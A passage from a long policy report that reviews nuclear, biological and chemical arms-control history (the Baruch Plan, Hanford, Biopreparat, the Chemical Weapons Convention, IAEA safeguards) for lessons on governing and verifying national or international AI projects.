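Five days later the Soviet delegate, Gromyko (1946), reversed that order in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, proposing to ban atomic weapons first. Countries would have had to destroy their bombs within three months of ratification, and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping the veto, according to an Eisenhower Library summary published by the advocacy group ICAAD. Gromyko told a committee in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. He said the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but with the veto the Soviet Union could have blocked any sanctions against itself.

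Each country asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

The Soviet Union was already building atomic bombs. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and Soviet spies had obtained information from Los Alamos. The first Soviet test followed in August 1949.

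### Why the plan failed

*The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb, describes six months of debate in which neither side changed its position. Documents from Stalin's files suggest that this is a little too simple. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation complained in October 1946 that his government seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. The next month Foreign Minister Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. Stalin's bomb programme continued throughout, and the proposal may have been tactical, since he also wanted to stop the Americans from gaining politically from their monopoly.

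At the end of December the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption. Talks continued until 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

Oppenheimer blamed the Americans as well as the Soviets. He described Baruch's plan as a negotiating position that could never have been the basis for an agreement. Summerscales writes that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the earlier report. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946, the US administration itself had lost hope in international control.

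Given the evidence about Stalin, a friendlier American proposal is unlikely to have prevented the Soviet bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his programme, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either. The Soviet Union might have signed a plan with no penalties, but such a plan could have been worse than none if the United States had disarmed while the Soviet Union continued its programme in secret.

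Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. The case does show that a government with a monopoly on a decisive weapon will seriously discuss giving it up. It also shows how little time there is to do so, because the rival programme was under way before the first proposal was ready.

### One international project for AI

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an AI organisation much like the Atomic Development Authority. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits fairly among themselves. Others could still develop narrow AI, built for particular tasks. *Taking control* (2023) adds closed facilities, an isolated network, security clearances, and a global cap on computing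 power so that MAGIC would not have to race.

Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss the political feasibility of the moratorium or the rules for enforcing it, the issues over which the Baruch Plan failed.

MAGIC borrows the idea of banning an activity whatever its purpose, but the ban would be less useful for AI. A uranium mine outside the Authority would have been proof of a violation, but inspectors who found a large data centre outside MAGIC would still need to find out what its chips were computing, because the work might be permitted. The strategic balance would also be harder to keep, because a country that seized one copy of a model's weights would have the whole model, while seizing an atomic plant would have given it only the material in that plant.

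Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences that make AI harder to control. Private companies already use AI across the economy, while atomic energy in the 1940s had little proven commercial value. Outsiders can also detect nuclear tests more easily than AI training. Once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, but better AI may keep adding to a country's power. AI is easier to control in one respect, because the great powers of the 1940s had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than the great powers do now.

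Intelsat is a less demanding model, which Forethought discusses in a 2025 note on international AGI governance. It began in 1964 as an American-led consortium to run communications satellites. Members voted roughly in proportion to their investment, and the American member started with about 61 percent. Other countries accepted this because they wanted the satellite service and their shares could grow. An AI version might let the United States keep most control while its allies received access and some influence. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a rival, Intersputnik. Similarly, an AI arrangement that suits American allies would not give China a reason to stop its own development.

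### The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator

With no international authority, each nuclear power supervised itself. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission made material for weapons and developed reactors. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own power reactors under licence, and told the commission both to regulate their safety and to encourage the industry to grow.

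These duties conflicted, because officials who found a serious flaw in a reactor design would also have a reason to delay the industry they were supposed to build. The conflict became obvious at hearings in 1972 and 1973 on emergency cooling systems, which flood a reactor core if it loses its normal coolant. Several government researchers testified that they doubted the evidence behind the commission's safety criteria.

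In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, largely separating the regulation of atomic energy from its promotion. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a research administration, which became part of the Department of Energy three years later, took over the rest. However, the new regulator dealt mainly with private companies. The research administration also ran the government's weapons plants and, like the old commission, supervised their safety itself.

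In 1988 Congress created an outside safety board for the nuclear weapons plants, but the board can only make recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with binding powers for a national AI project. The nuclear precedent suggests that Congress would find it easier to impose such a board on companies than on a military programme.

### Hanford and the radiation experiments

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for American bombs. Between 1944 and 1972 it released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131, a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid. The 1979 accident at the privately owned Three Mile Island power station released about 15 curies of it. Most of Hanford's iodine escaped in the first few years, before the operators let the fuel cool for longer and fitted better filters. They did not tell the people living downwind about the releases.

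In December 1949 operators at Hanford deliberately let roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air by processing fuel that had cooled for only 16 days. The Air Force wanted to test instruments that might detect Soviet plutonium production. The public learned of this experiment, known as the Green Run, in 1986, when the Department of Energy released some 19,000 pages of documents after pressure from journalists and local groups.

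The extent of the harm from the releases is unclear. A government-funded study of 3,440 people who had lived near Hanford as children found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated doses. The estimates were uncertain, so the study does not rule out that the releases made some people ill. While the releases were secret, researchers could not begin the study and residents did not know to avoid contaminated milk.

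Doctors working for the bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947 to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, information they wanted in order to protect workers. Almost none of the patients knew what they were receiving. In 1995 a presidential committee on human radiation experiments reported on these injections and several thousand other experiments. Most of the others used small amounts of radioactive tracers and probably did no physical harm.

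The committee also described a 1947 memorandum in which an Atomic Energy Commission official forbade the release of documents that discussed human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Officials used classification, which is meant to keep information from enemies, to keep it from patients and courts. A secret AI project would give its managers the same opportunity.

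### Kyshtym and Windscale

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Soviet Union, near the town of Kyshtym. The tank's cooling system had failed, and the waste dried out and heated up. The explosion spread about two million curies of radioactivity beyond the site. The authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people, but left many of them in contaminated villages for months and did not explain why they had to leave.

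The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, had described it in 1976, but the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed his account as rubbish. The CIA had received reports about it years earlier and kept them secret, perhaps because American officials feared questions about their own plants. A rival's intelligence service therefore did not make up for the lack of a domestic watchdog.

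Britain had an accident on 10 October, eleven days after the explosion at Mayak. Staff at Windscale, a state-owned site that made plutonium for British bombs, were heating a reactor to release energy stored in its graphite when they found the fuel on fire. The fire released at least 20,000 curies of iodine-131. The release would have been larger without the chimney filters that the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding.

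The British government admitted the fire at Windscale and within days banned milk from farms over about 500 square kilometres. This was far better than the Soviet response. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan would not publish the official inquiry's full report, because he was trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared the report would damage American confidence in Britain. The government released it in 1988. Parliament created an inspectorate for nuclear sites after the fire, but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority's sites, including Windscale.

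Private operators also hide safety problems. The Japanese company TEPCO admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records at its nuclear power stations. But TEPCO was hiding problems from a regulator that could shut its reactors, whereas at Hanford, Mayak and Windscale the state that ran the plants also controlled what the public could know.

### Why the US Navy did better

The US Navy has used nuclear reactors since the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. It reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. These are the Navy's own figures for a largely secret programme, but foreign governments, including Japan's, test the water for radioactivity when its ships visit. The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968. Investigators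 did not blame a reactor accident for either loss, although *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down as the submarine sank.

Other state programmes with small reactors had worse safety records than the Navy. A reactor built for the US Army exploded in Idaho in 1961 and killed three men, after one of them pulled a control rod out too far. Eight sailors on the Soviet submarine K-19 died of radiation sickness the same year, and an explosion during the refuelling of another Soviet submarine killed ten people in 1985. Government or military ownership therefore cannot explain the Navy's record.

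Much of the explanation lies in how Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme from 1949 to 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so neither could blame the other for a failure. His office was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal. He interviewed prospective officers himself, and crews trained on working reactors on land before they went to sea. Examiners could take a ship out of service if its crew performed badly. Rickover also gave up designs that caused trouble, replacing the sodium-cooled reactor on the submarine *Seawolf* with the water-cooled type used in the rest of the fleet.

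Rickover both promoted naval reactors and policed their safety, a combination that discredited the Atomic Energy Commission. So separating the two duties is not always necessary, though a government that combines them may be relying on finding someone like him. The Navy also had advantages that an AI project would lack. It improved one well-understood kind of reactor over decades, whereas AI developers keep building models with abilities they have not seen before. A submarine's crew lives a few metres from the reactor and would be the first to suffer from carelessness.

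### Whether public facilities obey the law less

Famous accidents are a biased sample because few people write histories of state-owned plants where nothing went wrong. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) is more systematic, comparing thousands of public and private facilities that do the same work under the same American environmental laws.

They expected public facilities to break the rules more often. A private company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. Penalties also work less well on a public agency. A fine comes out of public money, and a regulator can hardly close a city's only water supply. A public agency may also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which Kim takes as a model for public control of AI, fought environmental laws that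 stood in the way of its Tellico Dam. It lost in court and then got an exemption from Congress.

The first part of the study covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. The second part covers 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013, of which 89 percent were public. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for the state, the year, and differences such as a facility's type or size, its earlier violations, and the income and poverty of the surrounding county.

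| Violation | Average | Public facilities compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: any breach of air rules in a year | just over 11% | about 1 percentage point higher (9% more) |
| Power plants and hospitals: high-priority breach in a year | just over 5% | about 1 percentage point higher (20% more) |
| Water utilities: health violations per year | 0.15 | 0.02 higher (14% more) |
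| Water utilities: monitoring violations per year | 0.69 | 0.18 higher (29% more) |

The clearest difference is in monitoring violations, such as failing to test the water often enough or to report a problem quickly. These depend mostly on management, whereas a health violation may result from a polluted river. The differences for power plants and hospitals are small in absolute terms. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large facility under the Clean Air Act, the public ones still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

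The results on punishment are mixed. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the air rules were about 20 percent less likely to be fined, but almost exactly as likely to receive some kind of sanction, including warnings. Regulators seemed about three percentage points less likely to take formal action against public water utilities, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro answer that they have data on nearly every facility, so they are not generalizing from a sample. That is true, but it does not show that ownership caused the differences, because governments may end up owning the facilities that are hardest to run. Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, find signs that forces beyond managers' control affect violations at publicly owned sewage works. Konisky and Teodoro also count only the violations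 that came to light, and do not measure the damage those violations caused.

For AI, the study is most useful as evidence about how regulators behave. Officials were less willing to fine other parts of government even when dealing with ordinary hospitals and power plants, where nothing is secret and the law is decades old. A national AI project would be more important to the president than any hospital and could hide its violations behind classification. Officials would probably be much more reluctant to punish it, though this study can't be used to estimate how much more. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports the researchers' view that, besides privatisation, governments could give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

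The study cannot show whether a government would develop AI more safely than today's companies do. The private power plants and hospitals in the study faced inspections, binding standards and a real prospect of fines. American AI developers mostly have voluntary commitments, so they may behave worse than those facilities did, and a government project might still improve on them.

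## Biological and chemical weapons treaties

A domestic regulator can enter a government-owned plant, but foreign inspectors usually can't unless a treaty gives them the right. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not give them that right, and the Soviet Union violated it for 17 years. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created a permanent inspectorate. Syria still violated it, but outsiders noticed much sooner than they had in the Soviet case.

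### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. They may keep what they need for medicine or defensive research, so whether a laboratory is legal can depend on what its owner intends. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members, which once included the Soviet Union, can veto action there.

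The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention knew that its lack of inspections was a weakness. The Soviet Union refused to accept foreign inspections on its soil, and the United States did not insist on them. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969. His government thought such weapons added little to the strength of a country with nuclear weapons, so it believed Soviet cheating would not matter much. The convention took effect in March 1975 and now has 189 members.

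### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Two years later it created Biopreparat, an agency that officially belonged to the civilian industry for vaccines and other medical products. Some of its plants did make medicines, but generals ran the agency and the Ministry of Defence gave it its secret tasks. Biopreparat had five main research institutes, three pilot plants and five factories that could serve civilian or military purposes.

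Estimates of the programme's size vary, partly because sources disagree about whom to count. Biopreparat probably employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, put the whole Soviet programme at about 60,000, including the army's own laboratories and other ministries. Many employees made ordinary medicines or looked after the buildings, and probably only a few thousand specialists knew much about weapons. The Russian military has never opened the archives that might settle the question.

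Even on the lowest estimate of its staff, it is remarkable that the programme ran for 15 years before a senior scientist defected. Managers told most employees that they were working on vaccines or on defence against foreign germs, and told them little beyond what their jobs required. This should worry anyone who relies on whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project, which could need far fewer people.

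Many of those who knew the Soviet Union was cheating thought the United States was too. Alibek has said he believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of a weapons programme. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had predicted in 1946 that mutual suspicion would cause this sort of cheating.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 68 people. According to Alibek, who heard the story second-hand, workers had removed a clogged air filter and nobody had replaced it.

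Soviet officials falsely blamed the anthrax outbreak on meat from infected animals, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, Moscow repeated the story. Soviet doctors presented it to American scientists in 1988, and several experts found it plausible, since people do catch anthrax from tainted meat. One was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons.

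Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. In 1992 and 1993 Meselson took a team to the city, where they interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line, a pattern that tainted meat would not produce. This evidence was fairly easy to collect, but outsiders had to wait 13 years for permission.

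### Suspicion without proof

American intelligence agencies suspected from the 1970s onwards that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because satellites had photographed unusual buildings. From 1984 the US government regularly accused it of doing so. But the same building can be used to make vaccines or weapons, and foreigners had no right to inspect the sites.

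The United States also damaged its own credibility. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking villages in Southeast Asia with toxins, which became known as "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists examined the yellow spots and concluded that they were bee droppings. Their conclusion made the American claims about Sverdlovsk easier to dismiss.

The best evidence came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than Western governments had thought. Alibek confirmed this after he moved to the United States in 1992.

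Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's information secret and pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, privately, because they wanted him to stay in power and had other arms agreements to finish. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts were evasive, but the experts saw enough to convince them that the programme was for weapons, which the Soviet government still denied.

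### Yeltsin's admission and the visits that stopped

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, was the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the leak. Early in 1992 he admitted that the Soviet programme had continued despite the convention, and in April he ordered it to stop. The next month he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia's official declaration that year dated the end of the offensive programme to March 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

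In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, starting with civilian ones. Foreign experts visited several Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. On its return visits, Russia went to American pharmaceutical plants, including some owned by Pfizer, and claimed to see suspicious equipment there. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the visits had ended by the mid-1990s. Foreign inspectors have still not been inside Russia's main military biological laboratories. The US government's recent compliance reports conclude that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

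The Soviet Union faced few international consequences for breaking the convention. No government made a formal complaint to the Security Council, and Russia faced no sanctions for the programme after Yeltsin's admission. The United States paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research and helped pay for the demolition of a large Soviet plant in Kazakhstan. This was sensible, because unemployed weapons scientists might have sold their skills to other governments, but it did little to deter violations. The programme did the most harm to Soviet taxpayers and the people of Sverdlovsk.

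### Why the verification protocol collapsed

After the Soviet programme came to light, the convention's members tried to add a system for checking compliance. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and by early 2001 the chairman had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biological defence programmes and certain other facilities. It would also have created an organisation to visit randomly selected declared sites and investigate suspected violations when a member asked.

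In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and refused to negotiate over amendments. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose trade secrets and defensive research. The American drug industry, which remembered the Russian visits, had lobbied against them. In September *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects. Some came close to what the convention forbids, and inspectors might have challenged them.

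China, Iran and several other countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological equipment, and Russia had resisted intrusive inspections, but the American rejection ended the talks. At a conference that December, American diplomats proposed abolishing the negotiating group, and the meeting broke up in disagreement.

The Americans were right that random visits to declared sites would probably have missed a secret laboratory. But Biopreparat hid much of its work in large plants with a civilian purpose, and a protocol like this could have required the Soviet Union to declare some of them. The experts who visited in 1991 were convinced of the violation after seeing only four sites. Regular visits could have forced the Soviet Union to move the work elsewhere or take a much greater risk of exposure.

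The convention still has no inspectors, only a small support office in Geneva and annual declarations that many members do not submit. In 2022, Russia made the first formal complaint to the Security Council under the convention, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. It asked for an investigation, but only China joined it in voting for one.

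### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. It bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and covers the civilian industry that could make them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, employs the convention's inspectors.

Each member declares any chemical weapons and weapons production plants it has. It also declares civilian plants that make or use chemicals on three official lists, which rank the chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. A fourth group of plants makes none of the listed chemicals but has equipment that could make weapons. According to OPCW figures from about 2012, this group made up about 85 percent of the nearly 5,000 plants that OPCW inspectors could visit.

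OPCW inspectors compare what they see with what the government has declared. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes routine inspections as "cooperative events", and the American Chemical Society says the inspectors do not take an investigative approach. For most plants, the government gets five days' notice and the inspection lasts one day. Managers can hide trade secrets unrelated to compliance.

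The OPCW planned 241 industry inspections for 2014. At that rate, visiting every plant once would have taken about 20 years. In practice, inspectors return more often to plants with the most dangerous chemicals, so reaching the others takes longer. The organisation reached its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015, and OPCW (2015) reported that the four inspections completed that day had found the plants in compliance.

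Chemical companies accepted these inspections partly because they had helped to design them. Industry groups advised the negotiators and let governments rehearse inspections in working plants. The companies also wanted to separate their business from chemical weapons, and the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. These inspections are probably the closest working precedent for international inspection of private data centres. They show that companies can tolerate inspectors, but routine visits would be much less useful against a government that hides a site or lies about its purpose.

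### Challenge inspections

For such cases, the convention provides for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, declared or not, at another party's request. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls the right to request one a key element of the convention's verification system. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its 41 member governments vote against it within 12 hours.

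Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government accused of a violation gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. It can then keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours while the two sides negotiate over access, though inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime. Once they are inside, the government can cover sensitive equipment or limit them to some of the rooms. A 1998 American law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exception the convention does not contain.

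No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and may provoke a request against itself. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused government has moved the evidence, the inspection will seem to have cleared that government. The first request will also look more hostile the longer the procedure goes unused.

After a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury in 2018, the British government blamed Russia and accused it of having a secret chemical weapons programme. The OPCW identified the poison at Britain's request, but Britain never took the obvious opportunity to ask for an inspection in Russia. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged OPCW members to set a precedent for challenge inspections and to write down which rights a violator would lose.

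### Destroying the declared stockpiles

The convention's greatest success has been the destruction of declared weapons. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. Fourteen members, including some of these eight, declared 97 production facilities, which they destroyed or converted to peaceful use. The work ended on 7 July 2023, according to *Statement by the Italian Ambassador HE Augusto Massari at the 30th Session* (Massari, 2025).

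Russia and the United States, which had the two largest stockpiles of chemical weapons, finished destroying them late. The convention set a deadline of 2007, which members extended to April 2012, the latest date it allowed. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Destroying the weapons safely was expensive, and people living near the American sites objected to burning them. The other members reacted mildly. In December 2011, when both countries were clearly going to miss the final deadline, members voted to let them continue under closer reporting, with only Iran voting against.

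Missing the deadline was a violation, but a very different one from Biopreparat, because inspectors monitored the destruction plants and knew how much was left. When the American envoy told the other members in 2022 that 98 percent of the stock was gone, as reported in Arab News' *EU states condemn Syrian regime for using chemical weapons against civilians*, they did not have to rely on his word alone.

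### Syria joins and keeps some weapons

In August 2013 a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. Syria, which had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, denied responsibility but agreed to join and give up its chemical weapons to avoid American airstrikes (RTHK, 2026).

In the first year, other countries removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals from Syria during a civil war and then destroyed them. Inspectors eventually verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. But they also found gaps and contradictions in its declaration, and from 2014 on the OPCW refused to call it accurate and complete.

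The attacks continued. In April 2018, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, another suburb of Damascus. The attack killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). In 2023, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force was responsible.

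Greengarden describes a challenge inspection in Syria as "uncharted territory". Governments preferred that the OPCW and the UN set up special teams, first to establish whether attacks had happened and later to identify those responsible. In 2020 one of these teams blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

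The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the sites involved in the attacks, but Syria declared neither. In April 2021, OPCW members suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote, but Syria still did not make a full declaration. Russia had used its Security Council veto to protect Syria from sanctions and to end an earlier investigation.

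The inspectors in Syria did better than the outsiders who watched the Soviet Union. They recognised within a year that Syria's declaration was unreliable, and by then they had removed most of the country's known stock. The later attacks were a failure of enforcement more than of detection, because other governments knew Syria was cheating but could not agree on how to stop it.

### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

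Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors to investigate. The Assad government had declared 26 locations. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists more than 100 others that may have been involved. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 places, interviewed former weapons experts, and found traces of chemical warfare agents in buried barrels.

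That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in northern coastal and central Syria. Some of the rockets were the same type as those used in the Ghouta attack, according to a UN summary of a Security Council meeting in June. The British delegate called the find further proof that Assad had set out to deceive other governments. Russia's delegate said the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and that others should check its findings.

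Syria's new government amended the old declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage sites, some empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In July the OPCW restored Syria's rights, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction there since 2014. The bombs were empty, according to the American delegate in the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). So the finds confirm that Assad's government lied, but do not show that it kept a large stock ready for use.

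The inspectors succeeded because Syria's government changed. They had worked on the Syrian declaration for more than a decade without finding the bombs, and found them 17 months after Assad fell, with help from Syrian officials. The new government says it had also handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents by June. The Soviet programme was exposed in a similar way, when insiders defected and a new president had less reason to protect it.

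As of the OPCW's May report, 19 of the 26 questions it had raised about Syria's original declaration were still unresolved, and these involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. In early November, inspectors identified what may be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Syria's representative complained to the Security Council that Israeli attacks had endangered the inspection teams and forced some visits to be cancelled. The new government has also lost some of the evidence. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the authorities had reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

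## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, and nearly every country has joined it. It recognises five nuclear powers, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

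The 1946 plan for international ownership had failed, so countries kept their own reactors and enrichment plants. The treaty therefore depends on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that members without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to make them.

### How safeguards work

These checks, known as safeguards, start with a declaration. A government lists all its nuclear material and describes each plant that handles it, including the layout, the amount of material and the route it takes through the building. Inspectors visit the plant to see whether it matches the description, and choose where to take measurements.

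The next step is accounting. Each plant keeps books on its nuclear material, much as a bank does on money, and usually closes them once a year. The IAEA defines the material unaccounted for as

opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If the operator finds only 548 kg, then 2 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors check the operator's figures by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to the IAEA's laboratories.

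When the material comes in separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, as it should be for a stock of AI chips. With liquids and powders, some difference is normal because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the inside of the equipment.

Inspectors can't watch every container all year, so they put seals on containers and doors and install cameras. If a seal is intact and the camera shows that nobody touched the container, they can rely on their last measurement. They call this continuity of knowledge, and if they lose it, they have to measure the material again.

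The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and it makes up at least 20 percent of highly enriched uranium, compared with 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The figures allow for manufacturing losses but are not especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

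Inspectors aim to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to respond. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) sets out the IAEA's traditional detection goals, which the table compares with the agency's estimates of the time needed to turn material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
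|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, a well-prepared government could finish the parts before the IAEA was due to notice anything missing.

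### A bomb's worth of measurement error

The accounts are least reliable at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and extract the plutonium. Japan's Rokkasho plant, whose owner has repeatedly delayed its opening, would handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year at full capacity. According to Lyman, measurement errors at such plants are typically about 1 percent, which at Rokkasho would be about 80 kg a year, or ten times the significant quantity.

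Suppose that the standard deviation of the error is 80 kg and that inspectors accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. They will raise an alarm only when the books show more than 1.645 × 80 = 132 kg missing. If someone takes 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises from 5 percent to about 6 percent. The inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of noticing a theft only if it reached 3.29 × 80 = 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this calculation in 1990 with a slightly lower throughput and got 246 kg.

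To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, the error would have to fall to about 0.03 percent. Balancing the plutonium accounts every month would also help, because less plutonium passes through in a month. With a 1 percent error on each month's throughput, the detectable loss falls to about 22 kg, which is still enough for nearly three bombs. The operator would have to measure or estimate the plutonium inside the pipes and tanks every month.

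*Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, by the campaign group CNIC, reports the Japanese government's answer that accounting is only one of the safeguards, alongside seals and surveillance. This is a reasonable answer. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a small German plant where inspectors copied readings for 25 tanks from the operator's own charts. The operator could have falsified the readings, but would have had to make many charts agree. Such cross-checks make cheating harder, though it is hard to say by how much.

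Real plants have had large discrepancies in their plutonium accounts for years. By 1994 a Japanese fuel factory at Tokai could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. Much of it was probably powder stuck in the equipment, but the operator resisted cutting the equipment open to check until an American campaign group publicised the problem. Bringing the figure below 10 kg took more than two years and cost $100 million. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months, until the accounting staff saw that something was wrong.

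There is no evidence that anyone stole plutonium in either case. But if a government had been taking it, an innocent explanation would have been available for a long time.

### Iraq's programme beside the inspected buildings

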